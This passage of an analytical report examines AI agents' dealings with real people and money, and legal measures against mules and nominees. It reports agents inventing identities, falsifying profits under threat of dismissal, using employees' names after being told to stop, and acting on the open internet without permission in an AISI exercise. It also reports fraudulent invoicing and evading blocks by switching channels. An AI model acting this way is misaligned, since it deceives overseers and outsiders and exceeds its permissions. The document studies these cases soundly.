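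How often agents choose harmful tools also doesn't show how often they would recruit a money mule. Recruiting requires another person's consent, takes days or weeks, and leaves a witness, so an agent might avoid it even if it would buy something illegal in one click. To measure how inclined agents are to use holders, an experiment would have to let them hire people, borrow people's accounts, or recover the money lawfully, and count how often they chose to hire or borrow.

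The third experiment may be more relevant to agents acting as mules than to agents using them. An agent that completes a purchase without seeing what is wrong with it is in much the same position as an unwitting mule. Somebody who wants an intermediary could therefore use another party's agent, and the account on record would belong to that agent's operator.

Other experiments also found that pressure matters. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager, reading its accounts and reporting the results to the board. The prompt warned that repeated losses would lead to the model's dismissal, and indicated that nobody might be checking its work closely. All four reported correctly in the two profitable years, but sometimes reported a false profit in the three loss-making years that followed. The correct reports show that the models could do the job, which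 makes incompetence a less likely explanation for the false ones.

By contrast, in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents told only to maximise net income showed no misconduct, and none messaged its direct rival. The two simulations differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a threat, but the comparison does show that a model's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Apparently for this reason, *CoffeeBench* then ran separate experiments with a threat of replacement and with targets higher than any model had reached.

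Agents have also broken rules when they were not close to bankruptcy. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record in a simulated vending business while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a larger study in which 20 commercial models ran such a business for a simulated year. Business professor Eugene Soltes said that under similar constraints the models were as short-sighted and biased as people.

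An agent whose success depends on its bank balance has the same reason to skip a contractor's fee as to ignore a customer's refund. If it didn't pay, it would probably lose the contractor.

### Two agents told to earn their keep

Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive* is the smallest of these tests and the closest to an agent supporting itself. Chopra told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and pay it into a Bitcoin wallet. Each had an allowance of tokens, the units of text a model processes, and would "die" if its tokens ran out. One was told it had 10,000 left and the other that it had a million. Another AI model simulated the whole internet for them, including the websites they visited and the replies to their emails.

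Neither agent earned anything. The one with the larger allowance tried to register on a site for online workers. When the site required its real identity, the agent invented a name, date of birth, American address, phone number and education. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job, claiming experience it didn't have. The other agent kept reminding itself to stay within the law and refused to cheat.

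Two runs are too few to show that the allowance made the difference, and Chopra calls the study exploratory. The agents also started with no money, so they could hardly have paid a helper, and the test can't show whether they would have hired one. The agent that invented a worker was trying to sell its own labour and ran into an identity check. Inventing a person cost nothing and required nobody's agreement, so an agent might reasonably try that first and look for a real person only after the invented one had been rejected.

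Both agents decided early on that they were in a simulation. When Chopra added a statement that the environment was real, the agent became more suspicious. This suspicion is a problem for any test of inclination because it could distort the results in either direction. An agent may lie more freely if it believes no real person is involved, or behave better than usual if it believes evaluators are watching.

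### Simulated services and real ones

The TaskRabbit test was crude, but it involved a real website, payment and worker. The worker took time to answer, which is probably why the final login failed. A simulated worker would typically have replied at once, and the test might have been recorded as a success.

Simulated services can also fail to expose an agent's mistakes. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop with real customers, and for a time told them to send payments to an account it had made up. Nobody could pay into that account, but a simulator like Chopra's, which generated web pages and emails as the agents asked for them, could well have confirmed the payments. An agent that loses track of which accounts exist would have trouble managing even one mule.

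Better tools can reduce such mistakes. Anthropic attributed much of the shop's early trouble to a lack of tools, and in a second phase it gave the model improved web search and browsing, among other changes. These tests therefore measure the model and its tools together, and a poor result with few tools may underestimate what the same model could do with more.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a September review of AI agents, found no system with a general protocol for recruiting people, paying them and verifying their work across different organisations. RentAHuman provides some of this within its own site. Elsewhere, an agent has to combine the steps itself, and checking the work may be the hardest. GPT-4 could check its worker's answer by entering it on a login page, and it tipped the worker before doing so. An agent that had paid a stranger to open a bank account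 would find it much harder to tell whether the account was real, whose name it was in, and whether the stranger had kept a way to empty it.

Testing this properly would mean letting an agent approach real people and real banks, and evaluators have good reasons to be reluctant. AISI ran RepliBench in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where it could. Even its more contained tests can go wrong. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, recounts that agents in an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 acted on the open internet without permission and created fake human identities.

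## Reported cases of AI agents dealing with real people

In 2026, two start-ups, a mathematician and an online platform let AI agents deal with strangers, although evaluators have good reasons to keep agents away from the public. The reports seldom mention revocation, but most give enough detail to ask who started the arrangement, what people did for the agent, whose name the result was in, and what would have remained if the operator had revoked the agent's credentials.

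### A shop with two employees

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and left most of the rest to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to make a profit.

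Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes the company as saying that Luna uploaded the articles of incorporation to verify the business when it posted the jobs. An agent with a legitimate operator can therefore pass some checks with genuine documents and does not need an intermediary for them.

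Andon Labs formally employs both workers and guarantees their pay. If the company revoked Luna's credentials, the workers would still have an employer that could give them other work or end their contracts. Unlike the bicycle company's contractor, they aren't known to hold anything for the agent in their own names.

Luna also ordered internet service, waste collection and a security system. Those contracts are presumably in the company's name too, so the company could cancel them if it had a record of them.

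In its launch post, which blooloop quotes, the company predicts that its guarantees will become "intractable" once people can no longer stay in the loop. That seems too pessimistic about the legal side. A company can remain the employer of an agent's staff however little it supervises the agent, and the staff could still sue the company under their contracts.

In August Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan's account, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after the company asked it to look up its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so the operator controlled the decision at least as much as the agent did.

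Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes SFGate, a local news site, as saying that the worker had also charged snacks to the store's card. This is a trivial example of a helper using the controller's money, but Luna still needed its operator to act on it. The same page quotes *IEEE Spectrum* on another clerk, who sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a "coaster" that is a built-in electrical cover. Bishop and Snyder's point about depending on Charlie for an accurate copy also applies to a shop.

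### A café where the agent borrowed names

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona hired two baristas, set up electricity and internet, and opened trade accounts with wholesalers. By May, less than $5,000 of its $21,000 budget was left, according to AP (2026). An agent in that position might soon be unable to pay anyone, but the baristas' employer, not the agent, owes their wages.

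The AI agent Mona got a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't require BankID, the electronic identification widely used in Sweden. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from the company's own account. If a service requires BankID, the agent would have to ask a person to log in.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona twice used an employee's name without asking. It first wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department as an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under another employee's name. The two employees had done nothing, so they weren't intermediaries. But the department's file would lead an investigator to them, and revoking Mona's email access wouldn't correct the file.

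The company says Mona also asked the baristas to buy supplies with their personal credit cards on their way to work. This is the closest any of these cases comes to an agent relying on something a person holds in her own name. The sums were presumably small, and a barista left out of pocket could ask her employer for the money, but a freelancer whose only contact was the agent might have nobody to ask for repayment.

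It is slightly unclear which company the baristas could ask. PYMNTS says that Andon Labs employs them. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website names Vectorview AB as the operating company. The two companies are probably connected, because the start-up investor Y Combinator's page *Andon Labs* has "vectorview" in its address. An investigator would still want to see an employment contract to confirm which company is the employer.

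Willison objects that experiments like this take time from people who never agreed to take part, such as the suppliers who received Mona's emails marked "EMERGENCY". He wants a person to approve any message that affects outsiders. Requiring approval would slow the agent a lot, but it would probably have stopped the letters in employees' names.

### Accounts that outlasted the agents in July 2026

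AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI did not intend its agents to deal with the public, but in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions towards real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

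AISI gives several reasons for caution. It had deliberately allowed the agents onto the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, conditions that ordinary customers don't get. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

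The rate is also hard to interpret. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI ran that model 43 times, so its rate was about 21%. Neither percentage accounts for the links between runs. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Later agents found them and reused the accounts.

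This reuse is the best real example so far of something an agent obtained outlasting the agent. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. That stopped the agents, but AISI still had to work with GitHub to remove what they had left there. The accounts belonged to invented people, so GitHub could delete them without taking anything from a real holder. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have been in a project that he controlled, and only he, his colleagues or GitHub could have removed it.

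### Agents that asked strangers for money

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass and gave it email, social media and a payment card. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that they told it to sell novelty mugs and threatened to delete it if it hadn't made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor about its deadline, pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and sent out a stream of messages and posts, but it sold nothing.

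Like Mona, Cass used someone else's name. Fry's team had asked it to report a pothole, and it went on to write to Fry's member of Parliament and sign the letter as Fry. Fry also posed as an engineer called George and told Cass that it would lose its memory unless it disclosed everything. Cass handed over its keys and passwords, then posted them on a public website. Revoking the credentials is the right remedy for such a leak.

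*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on iLands, which calls itself a "user-generated agent network". The subject lines identified the senders as AI agents. One agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and had received no orders in 26 days. It wrote that every action drained its token budget, so it had to find work to survive. Its profile picture appeared to show a child.

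Yun's description of its budget may be accurate, but a recipient can't check it, or tell whether the agent chose to write to journalists or a user told it to. Either way, a person who sent the $20 would have been a customer or a donor and wouldn't have held anything for the agent, though the money might have helped keep it running.

These failures suggest that agents have trouble earning their own income, which they would need to keep paying helpers after revocation. They don't show that people would refuse to act as intermediaries for an agent, because Cass and Yun wanted strangers to pay them, whereas a mule recruiter offers to pay the stranger. The painters and baristas, whom agents did pay, seem to have cooperated readily.

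### Operators who supplied the bank account

Newer experiments have given agents bank accounts from the start. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a checking account with $250, a virtual card with $100 and a small phone app to promote. The agent earned no new revenue in 24 hours. A person or company had to hold the bank account for the agent, but the holder was presumably Bottleneck Labs, which also operated the agent and could close the account whenever it liked.

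Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that one of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that service providers blocked it. It then switched to Stripe, a payment company, and invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. No revenue came in. Because Bottleneck Labs had supplied the accounts, it was able to disable them and void the invoices. Qwen had moved to another channel when one was blocked, and an operator who revokes an agent's credentials one at a time may give it the chance to do the same.

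Andon Labs ran a larger test from 30 November. Three models started five businesses each, and each business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a few businesses that had real customers, including one that made four sales and lost $177. The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages, so the test can't show whether the agents would have recruited anyone.

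Bartolome's personal blog post *I Let an AI Register a Domain With My Credit Card* describes a smaller case, in which an agent opened an account for him with a domain registrar, paid with a virtual card and registered a web address using his details. Revoking the agent's access would leave the address registered to Bartolome, who could keep or cancel it. If the agent chose the account's password, he would also need to change that.

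| Case | Who started it | What people did | Whose name | What revocation would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Two took jobs; painters and a furniture builder did single jobs | Andon Labs | The lease, the jobs and the service contracts, which the company can end |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Two took jobs; officials handled a permit | Andon Labs or a related company; employees, on some letters | The jobs, the permit and the trade accounts; misleading letters in an official file |
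| July 2026 incident | AISI set the task; the agents approached outsiders on their own | A maintainer refused the code | Invented people | Accounts on GitHub, until GitHub removed them |
| Cass | Fry's team | Nobody bought a mug | Fry, on the letter to her MP | The letter |
| iLands emails | iLands, and probably its users | Journalists wrote about the emails | The agents, on iLands' own site | The profiles, until iLands removed them |
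| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | Bottleneck Labs | Nobody paid; one recipient complained in public | Presumably Bottleneck Labs | Unpaid invoices, until the company voided them |

### The missing case

No report published by early December 2026 documents an independent person opening or keeping an account for an AI agent in real use. The closest case is the worker who opened a 2Captcha account for GPT-4 in 2023, but that was in a test, and he used the evaluators' email address. The RentAHuman poster who offered $150 for each verified financial account attracted applicants, but nobody has shown that any of them handed one over.

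The lack of reported cases is fairly weak evidence that no agent has used a mule. The operators in the reported cases gave their agents cards, companies and bank accounts, so those agents had little reason to look for one. An operator who used a mule would be unlikely to announce it. If the police caught a mule who had taken instructions from an agent by email, she might not know that software had written them, and her bank would file the case with its other mule cases.

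There is no reported case of a contractor who kept paying an agent's bills after its operator had switched it off. This absence is better evidence of how common open arrangements are than the reported cases. Journalists have covered AI-run businesses eagerly, down to a single dismissal for lateness, and would surely have written about such a contractor. If this happens often, the contractors and operators involved either haven't noticed or don't want to talk about it.

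### Staging, publicity and hidden direction

Accounts differ widely on how much Luna decides. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the company's agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Moneywise reports that the company's staff still approve significant purchases, and SFGate's reporter wrote that people have to rubber-stamp every decision. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that no human approved that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. These accounts could be partly compatible if approval depends on the size of the purchase or has changed over time. But a reader who saw only the Fortune interview would greatly overestimate how far an agent had acted as a controller.

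Luna's own statements are also unreliable. It told NBC News that its work included signing the lease, though Andon Labs had signed it, and told Sherwood News that it owned the shop, though software can't own one. It also praised a tea that the shop doesn't sell, then emailed that it didn't know why it had done so. An investigator who asks an agent what it controls should treat the answer as a lead to check against the register.

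Publicity also changes how people behave. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) calls the shop a marketing tool and admits that his article contributes to the marketing. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes it as something between a stunt and a working shop. Andon Labs has a commercial reason to want attention because it has now opened a waiting list to outsiders for Pion, the platform its agents use to run businesses.

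The café's fame helped its early sales. Of the 44,000 kronor it took in two weeks, about 12,000 seems to have come from two deals, one with a man who prepaid for 300 coffees to give away and one with a start-up that paid to have a pastry renamed after it. An unknown café would have struggled to get either. People who enjoy dealing with a famous AI manager are a poor guide to how a stranger would respond to an agent she had never heard of. The staff are unusual too, because they know they are part of an experiment and their pay doesn't depend on the agent.

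Staging affects the Cass case most, since Fry's team set the deadline and invented George. The case is good evidence of what an agent may do under that kind of pressure, but it can't show how often agents come under it. Human Resources Director published its account in November, but the video it describes had come out by May, when the blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) recommended it. Anyone going by publication dates could mistake the video and the article for reports of two different experiments.

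Reporters also make mistakes about which company is behind an agent. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic, while Y Combinator lists it as a separate company founded in 2023. If Axios were right, a different company might be responsible for the shop's lease and wages. A payslip or company register entry is better evidence of who can end the arrangement than any interview with Luna.

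## Measures that act on the holder, and how well they work

When a money mule, nominee or contractor is the holder on record, the operator needs either that person's cooperation or help from someone with power over what they hold, such as a court, their bank or the company registrar. Governments have strengthened these powers in recent years, mostly to fight scams. Nobody designed them with AI agents in mind, and several work only when someone suspects a crime.

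### Freezing and forfeiting the money

In Britain, a court can freeze a bank account without deciding whether its holder has done anything wrong. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, police, tax officers and some other investigators can apply for an account freezing order. They need a senior officer's approval, and the suspect money must total at least £1,000. The court can make the order if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct, or that "any person" intends to use it for unlawful conduct.

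Because the test for an order concerns the money, a mule's honest ignorance doesn't prevent one. For up to two years, the order bars the account holder, any signatory and anyone identified as the account's beneficiary from taking money out. Investigators can apply without telling the mule first if a warning would put the money at risk. An order can therefore freeze a balance that the agent's operator has no right to touch, and it works whether the mule's next instruction comes from the same agent, another copy or a human.

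The words "any person" could be a problem in a case like Krook's pyramid scheme. If an agent planned a crime while its user and the mule were both innocent, no person intended the unlawful use. Investigators might then have to show instead that the money came from a crime. No court seems to have considered this question yet.

An urgent application can be quick, but some of the mules in Lloyds Bank's data had moved the money on within 15 minutes. A bank can act sooner by asking the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", in effect permission to proceed with a payment it suspects. It normally holds the payment while it waits. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Anita Clifford on Why Account Freezing Orders Are Becoming the UK's Go-To*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, reports 58,000 of these requests in the year to March 2025. They led to 2,048 freezing and related orders,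 or about one in 28. Some of the other customers were presumably innocent, and some may have had too little money at stake to justify going to court.

The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime denied* (2026) counts 2,653 account freezing orders in the year to March 2026, worth £277.1 million, up from 2,221 orders the year before. Thirty-nine of them made up £135.6 million. The rest averaged about £54,000 each, many times the €5,000 to €10,000 that a typical Irish mule moves. In 2022 and 2023, the FCA found that British firms dropped about 111,000 mules a year as customers. Even if every freezing order had been against a mule, there would have been only one for every 42 mules dropped at that rate, so banks act against far more mules than courts do.

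Unlike a freeze, forfeiture is permanent. A court can order it without convicting anyone, if it finds on the balance of probabilities that the money is tainted. According to the Home Office's *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026), 1,497 bank account forfeiture orders brought in £100.4 million in the same year. Dividing that by the £277.1 million would not give a success rate, because courts may have frozen some of the forfeited money in earlier years.

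Neither total shows how many holders eventually got their money back. The Act lets a court release funds for living expenses, a business or legal costs, and anyone affected can ask it to change or cancel the order. But a holder has to apply while her account is frozen. Spear's, a magazine about wealth management, reports concern that the tax authority's orders are hitting the wrong people. Those orders rose from 125 in 2021/22 to 341 in 2023/24, while the average sum fell from about £344,000 to £167,000. Smaller cases aren't necessarily weaker, but their targets are likely to have less money for a lawyer.

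American courts test more directly whether the person named on an account is the real owner. When somebody owes federal tax, the IRS can collect it from property that a nominee holds for him. Courts consider, among other things, whether the nominee paid a fair price, how closely the two are connected, and whether the taxpayer kept control of the property. In civil forfeiture cases, innocent owners have a defence, but the statute's definition of an owner excludes "a nominee who exercises no dominion or control over the property". A mule who proves that she only followed emailed instructions could therefore weaken her own claim to be an innocent owner.

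Both American routes may fail against someone who holds property for an AI agent. The IRS needs a taxpayer who owes a debt, and an agent can't be one. In a civil forfeiture case, the government has to link the property to a crime. None of these British or American powers would have helped the bicycle company recover its $3,000, because its contractor had done nothing unlawful.

### Restricting the person

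A mule whose bank closes her account can try to open another elsewhere, and restrictions on the person are meant to stop her. In Britain, a firm that catches a customer misusing an account can file a case with Cifas, which places a marker on its database that can stay there for six years. Other Cifas members see the marker when she applies for an account, a loan or a phone contract. The firm is supposed to have enough evidence to report her to the police, and she can take a complaint as far as the Financial Ombudsman Service. The measure works only if firms file cases, and they did so for only 37% of the mules in the FCA's count.

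Some Asian governments go further. Under Chinese rules in force since December 2024, people who sell or lend accounts can face limits on their banking and phone services for two or three years. Singapore announced in 2025 that it would restrict suspected mules' use of bank accounts, phone lines and the national digital identity, Singpass. That November, its parliament voted to let courts sentence some mules to caning. None of these measures seems to have been independently evaluated.

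Thailand's version is better documented, partly because it went wrong in public. Thai banks share a registry that sorts suspected mules by colour. As Vixio's *Thailand Launches Multi-Agency Crackdown On Mule Accounts* explains, people in the black and grey categories can't open new accounts or receive transfers. Banks only watch the "brown" category, customers whose behaviour looks unusual, more closely. Vixio reported that the central bank was about to extend the bans to two further groups:

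- "light grey", whose accounts are thought to have broken the law although nobody has reported them to the police
- "dark brown", whose accounts have not broken the law but look suspicious enough for the bank to report

The Thaiger's *Bank of Thailand intensifies crackdown on mule accounts* describes the policy as a move from acting on accounts to acting on individuals. Thairath Online reports that when victims have complained about an account, banks also freeze its owner's other accounts. This could seriously harm a controller who relies on a few people with many accounts each, as the Spanish fraud network apparently did with its 67 mules.

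It also makes each mistake more harmful. In September 2025 banks were flagging about 10,000 accounts a week, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact*. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that the freezes caught thousands of innocent people, including market traders and small business owners. Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts* reports that many retailers complained of having little or no warning or right of redress.

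The Phuket News reports the police's explanation that scammers had started to spend stolen money on goods from honest online sellers. A seller's account then received a victim's money just as a mule's would, although the seller had sent real goods in return. A bank that looks only at the payments may be unable to tell the two accounts apart.

The central bank replied that freezing was vital for returning money to victims, but it changed the procedure. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that banks promised to release innocent customers' accounts within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days, and to hold only the suspect sum. That would make a big difference to a trader who buys stock every morning. There seem to be no published figures on how often banks keep the promise.

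The freezes also affected people who never lost access to an account. In Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), the central bank attributes a surge in withdrawals to fear of account freezes, and many merchants took more cash. Cash is harder to trace, so the crackdown probably made honest trade less visible to investigators for a while.

Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025) describes binding rules on mule accounts that took effect in December 2025. Thairath Online reports that regulations due to start in August 2026 were meant to let victims claim refunds without waiting for a court order, and that people suspended by mistake could call a hotline. In September the central bank and financial firms drew up a further framework against illicit use of the financial system, according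 to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Unveils Framework to Shield Financial Sector from Illicit Activities* (2026).

The Thai government says it closed more than 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026 and froze 3.6 billion baht, about $108 million. Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that the authorities had assisted 862 victims. Even if all the frozen money had been in the closed accounts, they would have held an average of only $307 each, so many were probably nearly empty when they were closed. The totals don't show how many closures were mistakes or whether fewer people lost money to scams.

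Criminals can also switch to holders who aren't on any list. An article on the digital newsstand Magzter quotes a source at Thailand's anti-scam centre on "corporate mule accounts", where criminals set up or buy a company just to open accounts in its name. A ban on a listed person doesn't stop a company with a different director from opening an account. The bans may have encouraged this, but companies already appealed to criminals because they look more legitimate.

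### Making the receiving bank pay

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks that hold mule accounts to share the cost of refunding victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending money. If a victim sends £2,000 to a mule, her own bank must refund her, with some exceptions, and the mule's bank must cover half, or £1,000. An earlier voluntary code had led many banks to refund their own customers, but it gave banks much less reason to worry about customers who received the money.

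The rule acts on the mule indirectly, through her bank, which can refuse her application, hold an incoming payment or close her account, and now loses money if it fails to act. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, is the best evidence on any measure in this field. Banks told the evaluators that they had improved their monitoring of incoming payments and bought tools to spot mule networks. One said that without the rule it wouldn't have made major changes "on the mule side" at that time.

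| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments a month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses to scams with payments abroad | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Losses to scams paid through crypto exchanges | About £59 million (2023) | About £153 million (2025) |

Frontier Economics estimates that, after seasonal adjustment, losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The fall was largest at the firms that stood to lose the most money under the rule. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no reduction.

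This pattern is good but not conclusive evidence that the rule had an effect. Firms with an exceptionally bad year tend to look better the next year even if nothing is done. That probably can't account for falls as large as 94%, but it may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The evaluation covers one year and counts only losses that victims reported within six months, so it misses many investment scams, which can take 18 months to be discovered.

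The PSR, the payments regulator that introduced the rule, attributes the whole £73 million fall to it. Its evaluators at Frontier Economics conclude only that the rule caused at least part of the fall and that nobody can say exactly how much. The rule costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention and administration, so it pays for itself only if it caused at least 60% to 77% of the fall. If the £39 million rise in losses on payments abroad was all fraud that the rule had displaced, the net fall in losses would be £34 million, less than the rule's cost. Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. This is reasonable, but Frontier Economics can't say how much fraud would have grown.

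More recent figures look worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that banks recorded £316 million of APP losses in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, and that cases rose 25%. The figures come from the trade body UK Finance, which counts a case when the bank closes it, so some of the scams may predate the rule. Its total also includes payments abroad and payments by larger companies, which the rule doesn't cover.

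Those differences don't explain everything, because 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice within days or weeks. Purchase scams are small, averaging about £690 each, and Frontier Economics had already seen low-value scams rise in mid-2025. By contrast, firms closed about 58,400 reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025 (PSR, 2026). Most likely, the rule reduced the larger losses it covers, while small scams and those outside its scope kept growing.

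The incentive weakens once the money has left the first account. The half share falls on the bank that received the victim's payment, so a bank whose customer receives the money from the first mule doesn't seem to owe anything. A network could therefore keep its more valuable accounts one step further from the victims. Firms reported fewer measures against onward transfers than against incoming ones, and banks that sent the victims' payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

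It is unclear how much the rule harms honest customers. Frontier Economics found limited evidence of wider harm, and the extra checks applied mainly to riskier payments and customers, including suspected mules. The number of honest people among those suspects is unknown. A bank could also save money by turning away people who merely resemble typical mules, such as students with little banking history.

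The rule's effect on an AI agent's holder depends on whether a victim makes a claim. A mule who receives scam money for an agent exposes her bank to the same bill as any other mule does. A contractor who receives a client's lawful payment and spends it on hosting costs her bank nothing, so the rule gives the bank no reason to look at her account.

### Checking who is behind a company

Corporate mule accounts are one reason to check who is really behind a company. Governments do this with identity verification, which shows that the director on the register exists, and nominee disclosure, which is supposed to show whom the director acts for.

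| Place | Start | Main requirement | What it reveals about a nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2025, with a year's transition for existing companies | Directors and people with significant control verify their identity | That she is a real person; her nominator only if somebody declares him |
| Singapore | June 2025 | Nominees declare their status and their nominator; professional nominee directors need a registered firm to arrange the appointment and vet them | Her status, to the public; her nominator, to the authorities |
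| European Union | 10 July 2027 | Nominees tell the company who their nominator and his beneficial owners are, and the company reports this to a central register | Her nominator, if she tells the truth |
| United States | Exemption since March 2025 | Only foreign companies registered to do business there report their owners to the Treasury | Nothing, if the company was formed in the United States |

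The British identity check should make it much harder to register a company under an invented director. Like a bank's identity check, it does far less to stop a real person acting for somebody else, though it at least gives investigators someone to question. British law also treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person they are held for, so that person should appear on the register if the stake is large enough. But that depends on an honest declaration. The burden on each person is small, but Companies House, the British registrar, expected six to seven million people to have to verify their identity.

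Unlike disclosure, Singapore's vetting rule makes a licensed firm responsible for the choice of nominee. A firm that could lose its registration has a reason to turn away somebody who would sign anything for a fee. But the rule covers people who act as nominee directors by way of business, and an AI agent might just as easily approach a freelancer who has never done it.

All the disclosure rules depend on the nominee knowing who her nominator is. A nominee who takes instructions from an agent by email may sincerely name a client who doesn't exist, or name the operator, who has never heard of her. The European rule deals with this best, because it requires her to keep accurate information about the nominator and the people who own or control him. If she can't find a person or a real organisation to name, she can't comply and should refuse the appointment.

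The American exemption leaves a large gap. The Wangs' shell companies and the Nevada company that Sharman bought were all American, so none of them would now have to report its owners to the Treasury. American banks still have to ask about a company's owners when it opens an account. The Treasury created the exemption by rule, so a later administration could withdraw it without a new law.

There is no good evidence yet on how well the newer rules work. The audit studies of company sellers ended in 2021, before any of these rules took effect, and the number of directors who have verified their identity doesn't measure how many act for somebody else.

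### What an operator can do beforehand

The bicycle company could have avoided most of its trouble, without a court or a regulator, by giving its agent a standing instruction to make every purchase and hire in the company's name. The company would then have been the hosting provider's customer, and the contractor an administrator it could remove. Andon Labs' shop works in much the same way, since the company, not the agent, employs the staff.

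Under this policy, the company takes on the contract's debts and perhaps an employer's duties, and it can't use contractors who only work through their own accounts. An agent can ignore an instruction, so it is better to enforce the policy by restricting payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) recommends putting hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved recipients, as close to the agent's wallet as possible, where they still hold if the rest of the system misbehaves. With such a list, the $3,000 payment would have needed a person's approval, because the contractor would not have been on it.

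Where an outsider must hold something, the company needs a record of it. A useful register would give, for each person or account the agent has dealt with:

- the holder's name and a way to reach her that doesn't go through the agent
- what she holds, and whose name is on it
- who pays for it, and how long the money already paid will last
- any logins she has given the agent or keys the company has given her
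- who can close it, and how

The company should check the agent's own notes against its payment records and outgoing messages, since an agent's account of its dealings can be as unreliable as Luna's. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) proposes giving each task a unique reference that accompanies every request and appears in each participating company's records. Putting the same reference on a contractor's order would make her easier to find later. A register also contains personal information about people who may never have met anyone from the company, so it should hold only what the company needs to contact them and settle accounts.

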